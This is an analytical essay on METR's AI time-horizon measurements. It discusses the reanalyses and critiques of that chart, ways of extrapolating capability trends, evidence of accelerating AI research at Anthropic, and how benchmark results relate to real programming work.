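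About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Opus 4.6 it cuts the estimate by 40%, to about seven hours, and nearly all of that drop comes from the RE-Bench tasks. On four of those five, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0–50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The note attributes the improvement to Opus 4.6 being especially good at this kind of optimisation problem. If that's right, the gain was real, but a handful of tasks still added nearly five hours to the estimate.

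The task lengths are also noisy. An estimated 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four, according to the note. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated, just as the top scorer on a long leaderboard has probably been lucky. METR's longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than labeled, which would make the estimated horizons of the best models too long.

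To estimate the size of the effect, the note's author added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table shows the result for Opus 4.6 and the effects of the other changes.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the March correction | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
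| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

The noise adjustment is very uncertain because it extrapolates a pattern beyond the available data. The note cannot rule out a correction of zero or of 60%. A simpler check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths can't be the main reason the estimates are so long.

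In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks takes more than 30 hours. A model that could do a month's work might get about the same score as one that could do a few days' work, so a chart based on these tasks could have shown a plateau while ability was still rising.

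### The cost of longer tasks

METR needed harder tasks to measure newer models, and in January it was already working on additional long tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

Longer tasks help fit the upper end of the curve because models fail some of them. But they are also harder to time. Timing one person on a 40-hour task costs as much as timing 40 people on one-hour tasks, and some people give up before the end. This makes it more tempting to estimate the lengths of longer tasks instead of measuring them.

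Errors in those lengths matter most for trends measured over short periods. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times in a year. If the first horizon measured that year were correct but the last were double its true length, the horizon would really have doubled only 1.8 times, and the doubling time would be about 200 days. Over six years the same error would hardly matter, because it would be only one doubling out of many.

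### Why equal multiples need not mean equal gains

METR fits its curve on the assumption that a task gets harder by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in their reanalysis of METR's results by replacing log2(t) in the formula with a flexible function of log2(t). This function is the same for every model and can bend or flatten but never decrease. In a more elaborate version, each task also has its own difficulty, so some ten-minute tasks can be much harder than others.

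Both versions predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach. METR had tried flexible curves before without success. Nguyen and Fithian think those attempts failed because METR fitted a separate curve to each model, which left too little data for each curve.

The fitted function is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. On METR's straight line with a β of 0.6, every tenfold increase in task length lowers a model's log-odds of success by about 2. Suppose instead that going from 3 minutes to 30 lowers them by only 0.3, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours lowers them by 2. A model with a three-minute horizon would then succeed on 43% of 30-minute tasks. A small improvement of 0.3 in log-odds would multiply its horizon by ten, but the next tenfold increase would take nearly seven times as much improvement.

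On METR's estimates, frontier models crossed this flat region between 2023 and early 2025, going from a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the growth in that period was therefore easier than it looks on the chart. If ability had been improving steadily, the line should have become less steep once models got past 30 minutes, but the doubling time since 2024 is shorter than the one since 2023. That could mean ability was growing faster than the chart suggests, though changes in the mix of tasks may also explain the shorter doubling time.

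In the flat region, where tasks of 4 and 15 minutes are almost equally hard, a tiny change in a model's success rate can also move its estimated horizon from one length to the other. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they recommend publishing time horizons with a plot of how human time relates to difficulty for AI, so readers can see which multiplicative increases in the horizon are easy. The plot would matter even more for sets with longer tasks, where nobody knows yet whether the line has another flat stretch.

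### Errors in the human times

The chart depends on how long people took to do the tasks, but METR's standard intervals treat those times as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) drops that assumption. It accounts for uncertainty from tasks with few timings, tasks whose lengths were only estimated, and people who tried and failed, and carries that uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend.

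The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour estimate could become anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

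The formula explains why the trend is much steadier than the points on it. If METR hired unusually slow engineers and every task length came out 2.3 times too long, every horizon would also be 2.3 times too long. On a logarithmic scale, this raises all the points by the same distance and leaves the slope of the line unchanged. It does shift the date at which models reach any given horizon, by about five months at METR's estimate of the pace since 2023, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings.

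Failed attempts have a similar effect. When an engineer gives up on a task after six hours, that suggests the task would have taken them longer, but METR leaves the attempt out, so its average is based on the faster people. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28–47%. Kwa accepts that including failures would make the measured lengths longer, but says METR excluded them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also raise the lengths, by about 25%. These changes raise horizons, while most of the changes in METR's own note lower them, so it isn't obvious that the published figures are too high overall.

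ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers. This could change the doubling time, but it can't be checked with the public data. If the people who did the ten-hour tasks worked twice as fast as the people who did the five-minute ones, the second group would need 20 hours for the ten-hour tasks. Going from five minutes to ten hours takes 6.9 doublings, and going from five minutes to 20 hours takes 7.9, so progress would be faster than METR's estimate and the doubling time about 13% shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

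### The critics and Kwa's replies

In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) complained that 14 prompts had "ruled AI discourse in 2025". When the essay appeared in December, the best models had horizons of a few hours. Very few tasks had lengths close to the horizons of that year's leading models, so those few largely determined where each new model appeared on the chart. According to shash42, a developer could therefore lengthen a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests. Although shash42 welcomes the attention to long tasks, the essay argues that people, especially in AI safety, base too many forecasts and research priorities on this one chart.

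Kwa largely agrees about the shortage of tasks. METR chose quality over quantity for its first version, which was enough at the time but became a problem once measuring models required tasks longer than two hours. He also acknowledges that the estimates are imprecise. The original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and Kwa writes that he has "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because the models attempt the same tasks, but he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

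Another of shash42's findings is that accuracy on HCAST alone predicts the trend in horizons, so the horizon is largely an average score converted into hours. This supports the ranking of the models, since it doesn't depend on the details of METR's curve. A reply in the comments under *How to game the METR plot* makes the related point that many other curves fit the results reasonably well and still produce exponential growth. But the growth is exponential because the scores are converted into hours, so the claim that ability doubles every few months depends on human time being a sensible unit.

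The tests on private tasks make it unlikely that leaked answers explain much of the trend. Training aimed at the tasks is harder to rule out, because a developer can train a model on similar tasks without seeing METR's. Kwa concedes that labs can train on almost anything that a program can grade. To create gradable tasks that don't overestimate real performance at all, METR would have to make them more realistic than the labs' own training tasks, which he considers hard.

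Supporters of the chart often reply that other benchmarks show similar trends. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a different set of coding tasks, for models released between June 2023 and February 2026. That lies between METR's two estimates for the period since 2023. In a discussion at the publication Transformer, a critic of the METR graph objects that such benchmarks share METR's weaknesses: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and the leading labs tune their models for all of them. Language models, for example, estimated WeirdML's human times. The agreement is still useful evidence that METR's choice of tasks did not create the trend, but it is weak evidence against tuning, which could raise scores on all the benchmarks.

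Kwa himself also points out that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, so if longer jobs are harder for models, the model should have completed fewer of the expensive ones. Kwa doesn't know why this didn't happen. The time a human needs may predict difficulty well among METR's tasks but badly among others, and the same method has produced much longer or shorter horizons on other tasks.

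*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with reports from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The longer horizons are projections from Epoch AI's index, not METR measurements. So the comparison is a better argument against applying the chart to everyday work than against METR's results on its own tasks.

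Some critics think the chart understates progress. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* objects to using the same success rate for every task length, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. If engineers complete only 30% of the week-long tasks they attempt, a model that completes 40% is already better than they are, yet its 50% horizon is shorter than a week. Comparing models with people's own success rates would suggest faster progress towards human level, but the result depends heavily on which people are chosen. Using a stronger group of engineers moved the estimated date of human-level performance from early to late 2026, and the essay concedes that METR needs better human baselines.

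Kwa still defends the rate of growth, which he considers more important than the exact horizon of any model. The task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even fairly large errors don't change the slope much. He notes, for example, that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds. On a trend line through only GPT-2 and GPT-5, which came out six and a half years apart, the horizon doubles every 5.3 months with the 0.5-second figure and every 6.5 months with the 3-second figure.

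The reanalyses support him on this. They find large growth in the length of the software tasks that models can complete, even after every change to the curve, the task lengths and the treatment of failed human attempts. There is also good evidence that growth has been faster since 2023, though how much faster depends on the choice of tasks and on long tasks that METR mostly didn't time. The exact horizon of a recent model is the least reliable part of the chart. The data also don't determine the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results and found that they matched about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

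## Extending a trend into the future

A trend line can fit past results closely and still give a poor forecast. Extending it assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue, which past results can't confirm.

### Two kinds of interval

A confidence interval for a trend's slope shows how precisely the data determine the pace so far, while a prediction interval shows where a future result will probably fall. The prediction interval has to allow for both errors in the slope and the scatter of individual models around the line.

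Suppose testers have measured nine models, released three months apart over two years. The time horizon has doubled every four months on average, and a typical model misses the line by half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. If the y-axis counts doublings, the 95% prediction interval extends this far above and below the line:

t·s·√[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here, s is the typical miss (0.5 doublings), n is the number of models, x is the date of the forecast, xᵢ are the models' release dates and x̄ is their average. The multiplier t is 2.36 for nine models. Without the 1 under the root, the formula gives the confidence interval for the line itself.

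Forecasts can be imprecise even when the doubling time looks fairly precise, as it does here, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 5.0 months. The prediction interval for a model released three months after the last one extends by a factor of 2.8 in each direction, mostly because individual models scatter around the trend line. Two years after the last model, the factor is 4.6, mostly because a small error in the estimated pace builds up over that time. If the line predicts 100 hours for that date, the interval runs from about 22 to 465 hours.

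Both intervals assume that the pace stays the same. Testing a forecasting method on past data doesn't require that assumption, because the errors include the effects of any changes of pace. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) split its models into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. The best method used release dates to predict a combined score across several benchmarks, then used that score to predict the result on one benchmark. Its typical error for frontier models was about 8 percentage points, which hardly matters while scores are climbing from 20% to 80% but is larger than the differences people care about near the ceiling.

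### One projection with three starting years

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes in January 2026. A working month is 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, so the time horizon would have to double about five times (log2(10,020 / 320) ≈ 5) to reach a working month.

The five doublings would take 976 days at METR's doubling time since 2019 (196.5 days), 650 days at the one since 2023 (130.8 days), or 440 days at the one since 2024 (88.6 days). Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, so models would reach a month-long horizon in July 2028, September 2027 or February 2027, respectively.

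The starting level is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The table shows how many days the trend would take to reach a working month for each combination.

| Starting horizon | Trend since 2019 | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 minutes | 1,156 | 769 | 521 |
| 320 minutes | 976 | 650 | 440 |
| 729 minutes | 743 | 495 | 335 |

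The choice of window affects the projected date more than the uncertainty in the starting point or in the slope within one window. Starting from 320 minutes, changing the window moves the date by 536 days. Going from one end of Opus 4.5's interval to the other moves it by 186 to 413 days, depending on the window. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so the required doublings, about five, would take 532 to 800 days, a range of 268 days.

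The window matters even more for distant milestones because it affects the estimated doubling time, and an error in the doubling time makes the forecast date further off with each doubling. By contrast, if Opus 4.5's true horizon was half of METR's estimate, every later milestone would arrive one doubling time later than forecast, however distant it is.

A short window is closer to present conditions but contains few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for the trend since 2024. A long window has more data, but some of it comes from models that developers built in quite different ways. Opus 4.6 came out about 75 days after Opus 4.5, and the three trends predicted horizons of about 7, 8 and 9.6 hours for it. METR's estimate was 12 hours, but it was so uncertain that it was consistent with all three predictions and didn't settle which window to use.

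### Curves that agree until now

The projections so far have all been exponential, but an S-shaped curve can fit the same data because it looks exponential until it gets fairly close to its upper limit. If time horizons follow the standard S-curve with a limit of 1,000 hours, they are 0.5% below the matching exponential at 5 hours, 10% below it at 100 hours, and 50% below it at 500 hours. METR's estimate for a single model can easily be off by a factor of two, so nobody could detect the difference at 5 hours.

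Growth can also be faster than exponential. For example, the first doubling might take 131 days and each later doubling 10% less time than the one before. If each took 10% more time instead, growth would be slower than exponential.

| Each doubling takes | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 536 days | 3.2 years |
| The same time | 655 days | 7.2 years |
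| 10% more time than the last | 800 days | 20.5 years |

In the first row, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so the horizon would become infinite after 1,310 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when AI will reach various milestones using a model that is sensitive to a number of this kind. The number, called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the last. According to Thomas Kwa of METR, changing it can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on its value.

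Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for faster-than-exponential growth at some point. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of the tasks it could complete, so its horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. Cotra adds that long projects usually split into shorter pieces, so a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing up the work. She doubts this would fully succeed, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. Neither argument establishes when the faster growth would begin.

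A mixture of steady trends can also look like an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share increases. For example, if a company with revenue of 9 grows threefold a year and another with revenue of 1 grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from 10 to 37 to 181. That is 3.7-fold growth in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, though each company grows at a constant rate.

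### Moss's four curves

Jonas Moss tested four possible curves for ability over time against METR's data in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. The analysis uses item response theory and, unlike METR's method, lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Horizons grow exponentially if ability follows a straight line, and faster than exponentially if it follows a quadratic curve. A power law allows exponential, faster or slower growth, and a saturating curve levels off.

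The four curves scored nearly the same on a standard measure of how well each predicts results left out of the fit, but their forecasts were far apart. The table gives the average forecast date for models to reach each horizon at 50% success, with 95% credible intervals. The longer horizon, 125 years, is a level Moss considers for an AI that automates coding.

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
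|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss's dates are later than the projections to a 167-hour month, apparently because Moss counts a calendar month of about 730 hours.

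Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains once someone has chosen a curve. The quadratic curve's average date for the 125-year horizon is a year and a half before the straight line's interval begins. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date, but fitting it to the data hardly changed the date Moss had assumed beforehand.

In the comments, Kwa replied that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models. The curves still fitted about equally well, but the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet introduced a kink that a single smooth curve does not match well. The kink could explain why METR's doubling time is shorter when it is calculated over a shorter period. Either a single change of pace or a steady acceleration would produce that pattern,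 but only a steady acceleration would imply that the pace will keep rising.

Moss's other main claim, that METR overstates horizons at 80% success roughly tenfold, is more doubtful. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably differ partly because Moss treated tasks with guessed lengths like tasks that people had completed. Even if Moss is right, a lower starting level would only delay the projected dates.

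*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gave the most pessimistic reading of the data. It fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had already started to slow on 6 June 2025, so a plateau might be near. An S-curve of this type is at half its final height when growth starts to slow. METR estimated the horizons of that spring's leading models at about two hours, so if the curve passed near them, it would have levelled off at around four hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was three times that, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was higher.

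That forecast failed, but the explanation behind it could still be right. The paper proposes that models' basic ability had levelled off, and that training in reasoning then produced a second rise. A long trend could consist of several S-curves, each starting as the previous one flattens. Such a trend would continue only as long as researchers kept finding new methods.

### What would keep the trend going

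Developers can increase capability by using more computing power or by getting more from the same amount. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and extra computing power for the rest. If that is right, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285 days if developers stopped adding computing power.

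Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms a larger role, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated how many they took. If algorithms account for 80% of growth, the same freeze on computing power would lengthen the doubling time only to about 164 days.

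Both calculations are too optimistic about progress during a freeze in computing power, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress in algorithms too, after a delay.

Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of that stage. But a forecast based only on loss would miss any acceleration from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

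Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, and it may have given progress a temporary boost. Suppose a developer initially uses 1% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, then increases that amount tenfold a year while pretraining stays the same. After two years the two stages use equal amounts of computing power, and further tenfold increases soon become unaffordable. A trend measured during those two years would be a poor guide to the years after. This is a reason to distrust the 88.6-day doubling time as a forecast, unless growth now comes from something else.

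### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

AI itself could be that source, if it helps researchers build better AI. METR looked for evidence of this at Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR and that METR accepts no payment for such work.

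METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

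The confidence interval understates how much the estimate depends on the choice of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

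METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed when it began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

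If AI help has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each used to supply 0.5 units of growth. If computing power still supplies 0.5 units, algorithms must supply 1.5 to double the total, so they must improve three times as fast. Allowing for more uncertainty, she estimates two to three times. Cotra had no part in her METR colleagues' study and saw only the public version.

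Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing available for experiments stays fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done to double or triple it. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because the easiest improvements are found first. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain in their own productivity. These figures are close, which is interesting but not strong confirmation, because the calculation includes several guesses and staff can misjudge their productivity.

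Forecasts depend most on whether the acceleration will compound. Better models could speed up research further, which would produce still better models. But improvements get harder to find, and Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on Epoch AI's index in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the frontier isn't moving at four times its original pace. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later. If so, its models should now improve at a faster but constant rate.

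*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits the same chart differently, with a jump at Anthropic's Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this fit, AECI would rise by about 25 points in the next year, compared with 29 on METR's trend and 15 at the old pace, so most of the acceleration remains even without another jump. Mowshowitz argues that people who looked only at public models could still claim that the pace had not changed apart from the jump, but that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out.

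### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known early forecasting error comes from a contest that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021. Forecasters competed for prizes by predicting scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. They expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

Later forecasts of benchmark scores were much better. Epoch AI reports that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were roughly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a test of computer use. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters who explained their Cybench numbers had reasoned only that the test looked hard and had not extended the existing trend.

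Other forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was still 74.9% in August. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 were also somewhat too high on benchmarks, though much too low on AI companies' revenue.

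Cotra overestimated benchmark results once, then underestimated them the next time. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She had extended METR's long-run trend and added a little in case the faster recent pace continued. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. METR's set included 19 software tasks that it rated at more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

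Her two numbers are close to what we get by extending trends that start in different years. Starting from 320 minutes in late November 2025, the trend since 2019 gives 22 hours by the end of 2026, the trend since 2023 gives 45 hours, and the trend since 2024 gives 124 hours. METR's tasks can't measure such long horizons reliably, so we may never be able to score the forecast exactly. But Naam cites an estimate, converted from Epoch AI's index, that the best model's horizon at 80% success was already 26.7 hours on 1 September, and its horizon at 50% success would be longer.

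METR's first trend was also too slow. According to Kwa, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR published it, while doubling every seven months would have made them 2.4 times as long.

These forecasts don't consistently err in one direction. People have done reasonably well when they extended a recent trend by about a year, and badly when they ignored the trend or when the pace changed. The record is a biased sample, because forecasters who made a striking error have more reason to write about it than those who were roughly right. It also contains almost no ten-year forecasts, so it can't show how reliable they are.

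### 2027 or 2050

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts after METR's report. All the forecasters in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

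The team took METR's estimate to mean that AI has sped up progress about 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They then kept only the simulation runs that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027. When they also required the speed-up in May to have been 1.2-fold, the date moved later. Dates from such a small share of a model's runs depend heavily on its most extreme assumptions, and the team hasn't settled on why the model was wrong.

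Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They used the pace of progress, staff reports of productivity, and Anthropic's data on how much research AI does. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be, because several of these methods rely on recent data from Anthropic.

A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers on when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier forecasting questions.

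Some of the gap exists because automating AI research is a narrower milestone than matching professionals in every such occupation. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as the panel's, so most of the disagreement is about the speed of progress.

The panel answered before METR's report and before most of the year's results in mathematics, so its forecasts may already be outdated. The AI Futures dates are based on newer evidence, but they depend on a recent acceleration continuing or growing, and on an estimate of its cause that outsiders can't check. Results from the next year could narrow the gap. If AI help is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising at Anthropic and pick up at other companies whose AI systems are equally useful for research. If Anthropic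 has only caught up with an earlier change in training, its pace should level off.

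## From benchmark tasks to real work

A model that scores 95%, give or take a point, on the railway company's 2,000 timetable tasks could still deal properly with only 70% of travellers at the enquiry desk. The test measured timetable reading accurately, but the company wanted to know about the broader job of helping travellers.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people use it to measure. It is separate from accuracy. The company could shrink the one-point margin of error by adding more tasks, but the 25-point gap between performance on the test and performance at work would remain.

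That gap doesn't refute a claim about progress. If the previous model scored 75% on the test and 50% at the desk, both scores have since risen by 20 points, so the test is a good guide to improvement even though it overstates performance at the desk. But if the previous model already scored 70% at the desk, the higher test score didn't help travellers. Saturated benchmarks support a claim of fast progress in real work only if the gains carry over. Evidence on whether they do is scarce, because it requires measuring real work at two dates.

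### How benchmark tasks differ from work

A typical benchmark task is self-contained. The instructions include everything the model needs and make clear what counts as success, a program grades the result, and the model can finish without talking to anyone. The tasks behind METR's time horizons mostly fit this description. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that none of them involves a back-and-forth with a person, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration.

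Test makers standardise tasks because a program can then grade a thousand answers overnight, and because a comparison between two models is fair only if both get the same instructions. But standardising removes much of what makes work hard. For example, when a traveller at an enquiry desk asks for "the usual train", the clerk has to remember which one that is or ask a colleague whether it still runs.

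Some differences between benchmarks and real work make models look worse than they are. A worker can answer an AI system's questions and correct it halfway through a task, which most harnesses don't allow. Someone who knows the job can also hand over only the parts that the model does well. A model that fails a long task alone may therefore still save a lot of time.

Work also requires more reliability than most benchmarks can measure. Kwa writes that some tasks aren't worth automating below a success rate of about 98%, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. He estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty, to measure time horizons at 99% reliability. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

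### Passing the tests and passing review

Programming is a good place to look for a gap between benchmarks and real work, because the same code can go through both automatic tests and human review. METR made this comparison in 2025 with tasks from real open-source projects. The AI agent's code often passed the tests, but reviewers found problems that the tests didn't cover, such as missing documentation or poor structure.

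A March 2026 research note listed in METR (2026) extends the finding to SWE-bench. According to the note, the projects' maintainers would refuse to merge many of the changes that pass the benchmark's tests.

How much this lowers a score depends on how maintainers treat human work. Suppose a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks, and maintainers would accept 60% of those solutions. Only 48% of its attempts are usable without changes. But if maintainers would accept only 80% of human solutions that pass the same tests, they are three-quarters as likely to accept the model's passing solutions as a person's, which is a smaller gap than the 60% suggests.

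The effect on the trend is less obvious. If maintainers always accept 60% of passing solutions, a rise from 40% to 80% on the tests means a rise from 24% to 48% in usable code, so both figures double. The trend overstates progress only if the accepted share falls, which could happen if developers train models only to pass tests. It understates progress if newer models also write cleaner code. Automatic tests can also reject correct solutions, as they did for many of SWE-bench Verified's hardest tasks.

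### Trials with programmers

A randomised trial can directly measure how much AI helps people at work. For its 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they expected to take an hour or two, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

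Later that summer, the best model scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The two results are compatible because the benchmark measures what a model can do alone, without an explanation of the code, while the trial measured what it added to the work of people who knew their code very well and had little to gain from a fast tool that lacked that knowledge. The trial also covered a narrow sample of programming, with sixteen developers on projects with high standards.

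METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, and published the results in February 2026 (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The table shows them next to the original finding. A negative number means developers finished sooner with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
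| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so these figures don't establish on their own that AI saved time. Some posts still presented them as an 18% boost in productivity. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects that METR considers the data too compromised to support that claim. The trial needed some work done without AI as a comparison, but many developers had become so used to AI that they refused to work without it.

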